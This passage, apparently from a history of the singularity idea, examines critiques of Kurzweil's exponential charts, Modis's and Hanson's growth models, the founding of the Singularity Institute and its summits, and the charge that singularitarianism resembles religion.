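Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006) that an exponential curve looks the same at every point along it, so the present always seems to fall on its steep part.

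Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years. Someone plots the latest hundred years on a square sheet, scaled so the curve just reaches the top, and marks the knee, the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees. The table sets the quantity at 1 in 1900.

| Years on the chart | Value at the right edge | Year of the knee | Value at the knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 1 | 1872 | 0.14 |
| 1850–1950 | 32 | 1922 | 4.6 |
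| 1900–2000 | 1,024 | 1972 | 148 |

On a chart that covers a hundred years, the knee is always 28 years before the right edge. On one that covers fifty years, it is 18 years before the edge, so its position depends on the span of the chart and not on the quantity. The value of 32 is at the top of a chart that ends in 1950 but only 3% of the way up one that ends in 2000. Philip Winston made the same point in a set of drawings, which Kelly added to his essay. Each time Winston extended the curve by ten years and redrew it, the part that had looked vertical now looked almost flat.

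Kevin Drum of the *Washington Monthly* had noticed that Kurzweil's countdown stopped about thirty years short of the present. When he extended the line, it implied that the singularity was already happening. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

Kelly went too far in claiming that any graph with two logarithmic axes shows a singularity at time zero. If one major event had happened every hundred million years, the points would form a flat line with no singularity. The gaps between events on the lists do get shorter toward the present, but a list compiled in 1800 would probably have shown the same pattern, because people then also remembered their own century best.

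Kelly also questioned Kurzweil's assumption that humans could start a chain of ever better minds. He thought it might be true but that nobody had shown it. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but can't make a mind cleverer than its own. Humans might be in the same position, or might be able to build a mind equal to theirs but no better. Kelly argued that even such a chain wouldn't guarantee immortality, since superhuman intelligence alone might not be enough to defeat death quickly.

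Kelly considered the most important objection to be that people can't perceive such a change while they are living through it. Language transformed human life, but the people acquiring it would have noticed nothing unusual. He expected the next hundred years to feel ordinary, and people to realise slowly afterwards that something had changed. The writer Esther Dyson told him it was like waking up, which makes sense only in retrospect.

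### What Kurzweil conceded

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, published in May 2006, Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a straight line along a logarithmic time axis. He argued that a trend can be extended only along an ordinary time axis, and only if there is reason to think that new technologies will keep it going. He wrote that the countdown charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated.

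He still kept the idea behind the knee, and supported it with figures for the early internet. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million. This later growth changed the world, although the two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot.

This answer is good because a curve with no special point of its own can still cross a threshold that matters, just as the lily pads' growth becomes a disaster when they cover the lake. But the threshold then needs its own justification. Nobody has measured how much computing it takes to transform human life, whereas the size of a lake is easy to measure. Kurzweil used the brain as a comparison, expecting computers of the 2040s to be billions of times more powerful than simulating a brain would require. He gave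 no reason why the threshold should be billions rather than thousands or trillions.

Kurzweil also wrote that "singularity" referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity. He had made the same comparison in his 2002 chat with Vinge, but his book had introduced the word with a graph of 1/x rising sharply. In his reply he accepted that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

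Without a discrete event, Kurzweil still forecast very fast change around the middle of the century and claimed that people would find it hard to see beyond it. He could no longer use the long history of life to date the change, so the date depended on the trend in computing alone. He had also moved closer to Kelly's view of how the change would feel, since an astronaut falling through an event horizon notices nothing at the time.

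### Modis and the ceiling

Modis had reviewed Kurzweil's book for a forecasting journal and thought it unscientific. In 2012 he argued that natural growth never stays exponential, and that growth which seems exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepted that growth has limits, but put them so far beyond the Singularity that they made no difference. Modis tried to estimate how close they were.

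When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early part is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At p = 0.13 the gap is 15%, which Modis thought most people would notice. Growth that has just begun to fall visibly behind an exponential should therefore level off at seven or eight times its present size. To set a maximum for the remaining growth, he argued that a process can't seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a tree seedling below a tenth of its full height can still be eaten by rabbits. From three examples, he put Kurzweil's knee at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which allows at most fourteenfold growth.

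The minimum holds if growth follows an S-curve. The maximum depends on the seedling analogy, which computers contradict. Banks and airlines already relied on computers in 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, far less than a tenth of the number engineers later fit on a chip.

Enough time has passed to check most of the curves Modis drew.

| Trend | Modis's projection | What happened |
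|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a microprocessor | Less than eightfold further growth | From 3.1 billion in Intel's 2012 Poulson to 92 billion in Apple's 2023 M3 Max, which includes a graphics processor |
| Internet users | No more than about 72% of Americans; 33% of people outside the US and EU within ten years | Over 90% of Americans and about 70% of the world by the mid-2020s |
| US economic output | Growth slows from 2013 | 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2024, against 1.8% from 2000 to 2013 |
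| US oil production | Cumulative total levels off | Annual production more than doubled between 2008 and 2023 |
| World population | Levels off at roughly 9 billion | A little over 8 billion, and slowing |

Only Modis's population forecast still looks good, and even that depended on where he started the data. He got a ceiling of about 9 billion from figures since 1900. The same method applied to figures since the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1,750 billion by the year 2700, with an error of up to 75%.

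An obvious objection to any S-curve forecast is that a new curve may begin where the old one ends. Kurzweil's whole account of computing depended on this, and it happened in the American oil industry when companies learned to extract oil from shale. Modis replied that a series of S-curves fits under a larger S-curve, which he called the envelope, and that this also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

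In Modis's construction, the small curves are longest in the middle of the envelope and shorter towards both ends. He therefore concluded that a technology is running out when its products start to replace each other faster after a period of long lives. Kurzweil would have seen the same change as acceleration. In Modis's construction, a technology has used up 80% of its potential by the time product lives have shrunk to 41% of the longest. The method is ingenious, but it assumes the envelope it is supposed to reveal. The elements had an envelope because the number of stable nuclei is limited, which physicists can explain without fitting a curve. Without independent knowledge of such a limit, a forecaster can draw many envelopes over the same data.

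He also argued that societies restrain runaway trends. Road deaths in the United States stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years, although the number of cars kept rising. The example resembles the brakes that Max More described in 1998, but it includes a measurement. It is still poor evidence that Americans would restrain a technology, because they limited the deaths and not the number of cars.

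Modis fitted curves to his own milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the wait until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so a shorter wait means more change. If change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, the waits shrink by about half each time, as in Yudkowsky's series, and add up to a finite time. An S-curve fitted the data slightly better than exponential growth did.

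| Fit | Next milestones after the internet | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 | Infinite change by about 2023 |
| S-curve | 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270, 2515 | Ever slower change |

In 2012 Modis could see no candidate for the milestone due in 2009, and the predicted infinity never came. The S-curve may also have been wrong. If the spread of AI chatbots from late 2022 counts as a change on the scale of the internet, it came a decade earlier than the curve predicted. Whether it counts is a matter of opinion, and every chart of milestones has this problem. Modis also calculated from the symmetry of his S-curve that the universe would end in about 15 billion years, but lists of memorable events are weak evidence for such a claim.

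### Hanson's growth modes

Using economic output to study the historical record avoids having to decide which events matter. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, posted to the Extropians' list in June, Hanson (1998) wrote that world economic history looked like a sequence of steady exponential growth modes. He thought a faster mode might arrive within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Three months later, he pressed Vinge to justify an equally dramatic forecast.

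The paper behind the message was *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. It uses 54 estimates of world output, going back to 2 million BC, and describes them as a sum of exponentials:

Y = A₁e^(k₁t) + A₂e^(k₂t) + …

Here Y is output, t is time, and each A and k is a constant. A slow mode that starts large dominates at first, but a fast mode that starts tiny eventually overtakes it. Hanson chose the constants that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output.

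A plain sum makes every changeover sharp, so he also tried a more flexible way of combining two modes, X and Z:

Y = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

A large value of a makes the switch sudden, and a small positive one makes it gradual. Farming replaced foraging fairly suddenly (a = 2.4), perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry replaced farming very gradually (a = 0.094), since the two helped each other. Hanson preferred this version, which gives the following modes.

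| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next mode speeds growth up by a factor like one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson was less sure about when this would happen, and most of his methods gave dates between the 2030s and about 2160. In one illustration, a new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

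On this view, the growth rate stays the same for generations within a mode, then changes abruptly. People living in the middle of a mode cannot foresee the change by extending the curve. Hanson's 1998 position is therefore more consistent than it might seem. He denied that clever machines would automatically set off an explosion, but he thought history left room for a very large jump of some kind.

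Hanson presented the idea to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), where he suggested that machines with human-level intelligence could start the next mode. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2008), that growth could speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy that doubled in about 15 years would double in "a week to a month". But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by that much gives a range of three weeks to three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier paper instead. The article opened with the statement that Hanson expected a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution. He complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was "a bit too boldly" put, and that his last draft had claimed only that such a change might come.

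The main weakness is that there are only three transitions. Hanson treated the speed-ups as random draws from one distribution. If they are, a fourth draw has only a one in two chance of falling within the range of the first three. One of the three is the step from growing brains to growing populations, which are different quantities. If it is left out, two draws remain and the chance falls to one in three. Both figures assume that another growth mode will come.

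The estimate of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" also becomes much less precise if one uses the plain sum, which puts the next doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. That version needs four modes, including an extra one between farming and industry that doubles every 58 years. The industrial mode then doubles every 15 years. The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

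Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold growth, and it has done no better since. It predicted that annual growth would rise to about 5.5% by 2020, enough to double output in under 13 years, but world output took about 19 years to double after 2000.

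### Hyperbolas fitted to world output

The main alternative to a sequence of growth modes is a smooth hyperbola. Hanson fitted one to his data and found an average error of 10%, with output becoming infinite in 2004. This comparison favours the modes more than it should, because each version of his own model has eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbola has three.

The economist Michael Kremer had given the hyperbola an economic explanation in 1993. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population produces more ideas, and everyone can benefit from them. For most of history, better technology also increased the population instead of making people richer, which completes von Foerster's loop. Kremer extended the population series back a million years and found that the growth rate rose slightly faster than population.

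Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output and allowed for chance. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where s and B are constants and δ is a small constant rate of loss. Growth is exponential on average if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The median date for infinite output was 2047. The chance that output would never become infinite was about one in 10⁶⁹.

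That tiny probability assumes that the equation is right, and recent growth suggests it isn't. Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026, but the world economy has grown by about 3% a year. Roodman found the same problem. Growth ran above the middle of his predicted range during the industrial revolution, but has fallen further and further down it since 1960. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, a plainer account of the work, he points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so this one might too.

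He did not expect infinite output, but he thought the mathematics showed how unstable growth is when everything that drives it also depends on it. In such a model, output either takes off or collapses, and growth is steady only if the economist assumes it. In his illustrative model, growth explodes even with the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, because a richer economy also supplies more people and capital. But when he added natural resources that production uses up, the approaching explosion drove output to zero.

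Richer economies stopped producing more people when birth rates fell, which is also why von Foerster's forecast failed. The long record therefore gives some reason to expect faster growth if machines do the work that additional researchers would have done, but it doesn't show that machines will do so.

### Guesses about the distant past

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, doubted in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) that estimates for ancient times were good enough to show that growth had accelerated smoothly. If they aren't, the evidence may fit a few abrupt changes just as well.

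The way the numbers were produced supports him. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for the longtermism book *What We Owe the Future*, examined six population datasets and called the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". The datasets rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures, so the datasets' agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

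Output is harder to estimate than population. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a head in 10,000 BC and filled many of the later gaps by assuming that income rose along with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became better off. When he raised or lowered his ancient figures to allow for error, the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But he moved them all in the same direction each time, which doesn't test whether growth was smooth or came in steps.

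The evidence for Hanson's foraging mode is even weaker. He had two population figures for the time before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The earlier figure comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, and those ancestors may have been a small part of the population at the time. Roodman found an apparent slip in the calculation behind the later figure. Multiplying its population density by its inhabited area gives 9.65 million, which is more than the usual estimates for 25,000 BC. With that correction, the population would have shrunk during a period when, by Hanson's account, it doubled every 224,000 years.

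Better data exist for recent centuries, and some economists have used them to ask whether growth is even exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He found that it rises by a steady amount each year, rather than by a steady percentage as growth theory usually assumes. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, it reaches 150 after fifty years, and its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.67%. At a constant 1%, it would reach 164. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts also match it.

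Linear productivity growth counts against a smooth hyperbola, at least over the periods with good data. It also counts against Kurzweil's claim that overall progress doubles every decade, to the extent that productivity measures progress. But productivity leaves out growth that comes from adding workers and machines, so a world that could manufacture its workers might behave differently. Philippon also found that the yearly productivity gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Long steady stretches with occasional jumps resemble Hanson's modes, though the growth between jumps is linear and the jumps are far smaller than a hundredfold. Three jumps in almost four centuries also give little idea of when another might come.

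## The singularity movement and the charge of religion, 2000 to 2013

By the time critics were checking Kurzweil's charts, the Singularity movement also had a research institute, a yearly conference and a company that trained executives. The institute grew out of the Extropians' email list, where some members were already complaining that belief in the Singularity was turning into a religion.

### From an email list to an institute

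The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the Extropians' magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved online in 1997. Some members of the group wanted to do more than discuss ideas. During the debate that Hanson organised in September 1998, den Otter, a member of the email list, suggested acquiring wealth "by any effective means" to set up a research facility for superintelligence (den Otter, 1998, *Singularity mailing list*). Mitchell Porter responded by starting a separate email list on the subject.

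On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published "The Singularitarian Principles", a statement for people who meant to work towards the Singularity. In February the first message appeared on a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". The name came from his scale, which ranked people by the most startling future technology they could discuss calmly. The Singularity was at the top. On 27 July, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. The encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names the Atkinses as the institute's first funders.

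The institute originally aimed to speed up AI development. From 2005 it focused on the danger that superintelligent machines might pose to people.

### Predicting the event or shaping it

In June 2002, soon after Kurzweil's online chat with Vinge, Goertzel told the SL4 list that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil wanted only to predict it. Whenever anyone raised the idea of influencing it, he said, Kurzweil reacted with "blank incomprehension".

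Yudkowsky thought this came from the way Kurzweil argued in public. Kurzweil succeeded when he convinced an audience that the Singularity would happen. Saying that a certain project would improve the chances of a good outcome implied that things might go wrong without it, which sounded like a weakness in his argument. Yudkowsky believed Kurzweil spoke only of copying the brain for the same reason. A theory of intelligence might produce AI sooner, but it was harder to defend on television.

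Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil's curves left out the effects of superhuman minds. He had once asked Kurzweil why machines that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that such machines were another reason to expect Moore's law to continue to hold. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was using the word "Singularity" for "the ordinary progress of technology".

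The second complaint is fair, since Kurzweil's formula hardly changes pace after machines reach human level. The first is only partly fair. Kurzweil (2001) wrote in *ONE HALF OF AN ARGUMENT* that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable. He told More in 2002 that technology could go badly wrong and needed ethical attention, but also that stopping its progress was "essentially impossible". In his view, people could affect how they used technology but hardly how fast it came, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to influence both.

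People can sometimes predict things that they can also influence. A demographer can forecast next year's births quite well, although every couple decides for itself, because millions of separate decisions average out. If the first superhuman machine comes from one project, a few people's choices could change both the date and the result, with no such averaging. Kurzweil's confidence therefore made more sense for the price of computing, to which thousands of companies contributed, than for the arrival of that first machine, which was the event Yudkowsky cared about.

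Yudkowsky called his group "people with a cause" and Kurzweil "a man with an idea". Yudkowsky still thought Kurzweil's publicity probably did some good, because curious readers might look up the word "singularity" and find the institute.

### The summits, and who paid for them

Four years later, on 13 May 2006, the two sides shared a stage at the first Singularity Summit, in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, where Kurzweil gave the keynote speech. Yudkowsky (2006) sent the press release to the SL4 list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the event, and the co-sponsors included the institute, Kurzweil's website, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Entry was free, and a listing by michaelroyames (2006), *singularity summit at stanford*, put the seating capacity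 at about 1,800.

Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that more than 800 people attended the 2009 summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Thiel had by then given the institute more than $100,000. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) found the audience mostly male, with programmers, academics and young entrepreneurs alongside some New Age types "looking for transcendence".

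The Singularity Summit usually drew over 800 people, according to MIRI's own page about the conference, *Singularity Summit*. But the institute lost money on an additional summit in Salt Lake City because fewer people came than it had expected, according to *Singularity Institute Summit in Salt Lake City* (2011), an enthusiastic account by an attendee. The 2012 summit in San Francisco drew several hundred people, according to Mic's *Human Immortality*.

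Sceptics spoke at the summits too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and the journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008. In 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year. David Brin called his 2011 talk "So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?"

The institute's change of purpose confused some observers. In April 2006, in the comments under Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Kip Werking wrote that the institute's members seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the institute, replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then asked why they wanted to hasten something they feared, and quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as accelerating the Singularity.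 Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the aim was to find out whether anyone could build Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to be safe for people, and if so, to build it.

Emerson's answer assumes, as Vinge had, that somebody will build self-improving machines whatever any one group does. A group that accepts this can fear the event and still want to be the first to build a safe design. Werking accepted the assumption but said that his own contribution would be worthless, like one vote in a presidential election. The comparison is poor because a single vote counts for little among millions, whereas the institute had told its readers that only "a tiny handful of people" were trying to do anything.

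Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California in 2008. It offered short programmes for entrepreneurs and executives, and was never an accredited university. It later co-produced the summits. At the end of 2012 Yudkowsky's institute sold the university the conference and the "Singularity Institute" name. In 2013, as EA Forum's *machine intelligence research institute* records, the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It later found larger donors, and by July 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14.7 million.

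### Yudkowsky's three schools

Speakers at the same summit could mean different things by "the Singularity". In September 2007, Yudkowsky tried to separate these meanings into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
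| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves that give fairly precise dates for new inventions | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, the writer Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
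| Intelligence explosion | Minds that raise intelligence can use the gain to raise it again | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, so superintelligence arrives quickly | Good and Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other. If advances in technology already speed up further advances, better minds will strengthen that feedback, and a world full of them will probably be strange.

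The strong claims contradict one another. A curve that dates inventions as far ahead as 2099 conflicts with the event horizon. It also conflicts with the intelligence explosion, because the curve describes progress made by human engineers, and progress would depart from it once much faster minds took over their work. Yudkowsky gave no example of a conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, but someone who says that superhuman minds will improve themselves until they run into physical limits is predicting what those minds will do, which the event horizon rules out.

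Yudkowsky compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement sets off k others on average. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements, including itself. That is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1.1, the hundredth round alone contains nearly 14,000, and the total has no limit. A small change in k near 1 therefore makes an enormous difference. But the comparison with a bomb doesn't supply a value for k, or say how long each round takes. Physicists can measure both for uranium. Yudkowsky simply expected the rounds to get much shorter once minds ran on transistors instead of neurons.

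The scheme works well for identifying people who hold incompatible beliefs, such as Kurzweil, who believed both that trend curves could predict dates and that foresight had a limit. It describes Vinge less well, although he was the only advocate Yudkowsky listed for the event horizon. Vinge had also relied on Good's feedback loop, and in 1998 he had already softened his claim that the future beyond the singularity was unknowable.

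### Worship and passivity

In December 1996 a member of the Extropians' list wrote that "there is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and that a good future would take critical thinking and hard work. The thread also contained the charge that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky, then seventeen, answered in *Re: Singularity-worship* that his views came from meeting minds better than his own, as when he read the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and from seeing how much faster more able people work, not from "the tradition of the Apocalypse".

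He told the others that they couldn't appreciate his point because they had never faced anything smarter than themselves, and that any argument they could make came from a "merely human mind". This was not the best way to answer a charge of religion. He was appealing to a private experience that his listeners couldn't share and no argument could count against, which is close to appealing to revelation. His answer about passivity was better, because he wanted people to create greater intelligence as soon as possible, which would take a great deal of work, and leave later problems to it.

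Eight months later, Yudkowsky conceded part of the point. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997), he told the list about a professor who was producing "more efficient chickens". After reading Yudkowsky's essay on the Singularity, the professor said he might retire, since everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by pointing out that the chickens would help feed people in the meantime. Yudkowsky credited Sandberg, who he thought had made the original charge, with being right.

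In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More expressed the same worry. The two discussed people who wanted to live for centuries but who, according to More, didn't exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He blamed a widespread human attraction to beliefs that promise salvation. The only advantage he saw in such passive belief was that it might replace religious beliefs he considered much more unreasonable.

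These complaints are about how believers behave, and they could be right even if the Singularity were certain, since a person who stops exercising in 2002 may not live to see it. The only evidence is one professor and More's impression of his acquaintances. That is enough to show that the idea can make people passive, but not how often it does. The institute's founders had clearly reacted the opposite way.

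### The rapture for nerds

Some Christians expect a rapture, in which God suddenly takes believers up to heaven. By September 1997, Damien Sullivan was calling some members of the list "Rapturists" (*Re: Singularity: Generation gap*).

The better-known version of the joke comes from *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. According to the SF Encyclopedia, one of its characters calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". A year later, Shalizi (1999) used the phrase in the title of a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. Cory Doctorow wrote in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004) that he and Stross had taken the title of their book, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, from MacLeod.

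MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online discussion with Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), Stross said that MacLeod claimed to have picked it up somewhere else, though Stross couldn't remember where. Doctorow found parts of the singularity story as exciting as its promoters did, and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater".

### A long line of disappointed hopes

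David Brin made a more serious comparison with religion in a comment he sent to Hanson in 1998. He wrote that people had always hoped to reach a higher state of being, usually through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, and he used "techno-transcendentalism" to mean the hope of reaching it through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, the 1950s enthusiasts who promised nuclear power too cheap to meter, and the advocates of space colonies in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought such hopes often came with contempt for the society of the day, which had not always been kind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

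Brin's history can support an argument that doesn't depend on any view about religion. If confident people have often promised that technology would transform human life, and have nearly always been wrong, the next such promise should start with a low probability. This is a reasonable starting point, but the result depends on which promises are counted. An engineer of the 1880s who said that electricity would transform ordinary life was right, and so were the doctors who promised to rid the world of smallpox.

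Brin himself then said he thought a singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He expected weapons of mass destruction to spread until only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people. This is a reason to hope for such growth rather than to expect it, which makes his argument a good example of the habit he had just described.

In *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO*, Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked "cybernetic totalism", his name for six beliefs he found among his friends and colleagues. The first is that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and the second is that people are nothing more than such patterns. The last is that computers will overwhelm everything else at some moment in the near future, "maybe in about the year 2020", after which being human will be impossible or unrecognisably different. Lanier called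 this an eschatology, a theological doctrine of last things.

His main argument against it was practical. People reasoned about ideal computers, but real ones break down for obscure reasons and are hard to improve. Somebody would have to write the software that started the process, and he saw no evidence that anyone could. He thought believers therefore assumed that software would somehow evolve by itself once the hardware was fast enough.

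In a later addition, *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) objected to graphs built from hand-picked milestones. As a child in the 1960s, he had felt that moral progress was speeding up towards a singularity. Anyone could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and gay rights on a chart, and the curve would have shot upwards around 1969. The trend was real, but the moral singularity did not happen. Lanier thought a pessimist could just as easily choose events that showed space exploration curving towards its end. Kelly and Modis later raised a similar objection to hand-picked milestones, and Lanier's version holds without any mention of religion.

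Anders Sandberg agreed with some of this. In *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"* he told the Extropians' mailing list that a great deal of writing about technology and eschatology was badly thought out, and that he had written some of it.

### What scholars of religion added

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, studied the resemblance in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who felt alienated from the world and expected a perfect new one soon, where they would live on in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, computers supplied the new world, and the purified body was a mind copied into a machine. Geraci was mostly interested in how people benefited from telling these stories, such as by winning public prestige for robotics and AI,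 rather than in proving the stories false.

Later writers have concentrated on Kurzweil. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), Meghan O'Gieblyn described becoming absorbed in his work after she had studied at a Bible college and then lost her faith. Her teachers had divided history into ages leading up to the return of Christ, and Kurzweil's epochs gave her something similar. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of Kurzweil, cites his promise that anyone alive at the time will live as long as they want. He said in 2009 that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, but he was still ageing when he turned 76 that year. He told an audience in Texas that from 2029 diligent people would gain back at least a year of life for every year that passed.

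Kelly once remarked that those who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die. Stuart Armstrong, who spoke at the 2012 summit, and Kaj Sotala tested this on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no tendency for the dates to fall just before the predictor's expected death. Experts and amateurs alike most often predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. This suggests that forecasters had little to go on, but it doesn't show that fear of death produced their dates.

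### The replies

Kurzweil told Lanier that 2020 was at least twenty years too early for the Singularity. He denied that it would bring doom or cataclysm, and called it "neither utopian nor dystopian", because technology increases people's power to destroy as well as to create.

He then wrote that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, that people have described God as having these qualities without limit, and that evolution is therefore moving in "a spiritual direction". This strongly supports Lanier's charge of religion. Kurzweil also suggested to More that people might long for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", and that religions might have hijacked the idea. But natural selection can't adapt a species to an event that hasn't happened yet, and wanting something to happen isn't evidence that it will.

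Yudkowsky replied in 2007 that the charge did not address the arguments. He described a fourth meaning of the Singularity, which he called "apocalyptism" and said people invented after reading "a blog post about a newspaper article". In this version, some crazy nerds think that something huge is going to happen, and their belief is "geek religion". Someone who has heard only this version doesn't know the ideas of any of the three schools, and so can't refute them. He was right about the careless critics, but Lanier had discussed software, hardware trends and evolution at length, and Brin knew Vinge's idea well.

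The logical point behind the reply is sound. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, they would announce a date for the end of civilisation, and a small group of people would urge everyone to act before it was too late. Their warning would closely resemble a religious prophecy, but it would be correct. Stross ignored this difference between resembling a religion and being wrong in a 2018 talk, *dude you broke the future*. He said that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion" and dropped the subject, partly for that reason and partly because he saw little evidence of human-like, self-directed AI coming soon. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens the second reason but doesn't affect the first.

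The resemblance can still affect how much weight to give to other people's belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × P(movement if true)/P(movement if false)

Here P(movement if true) is the probability that an enthusiastic movement would form if the Singularity were really coming, and P(movement if false) is the probability that one would form anyway. Suppose someone initially gives the Singularity a 10% chance. If people want salvation so badly that a movement would be equally likely to form either way, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The existence of eager believers is then no evidence for or against the claim. A critic who wants to lower the estimate needs another argument, such as the history of failed promises that Brin describes or Lanier's doubts about software.

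Some people were never embarrassed by the movement's resemblance to religion. The account of the Salt Lake City summit suggested that Christians who attended might regard research against ageing as a Christian duty.

### Whether the date or the suddenness drew the charge

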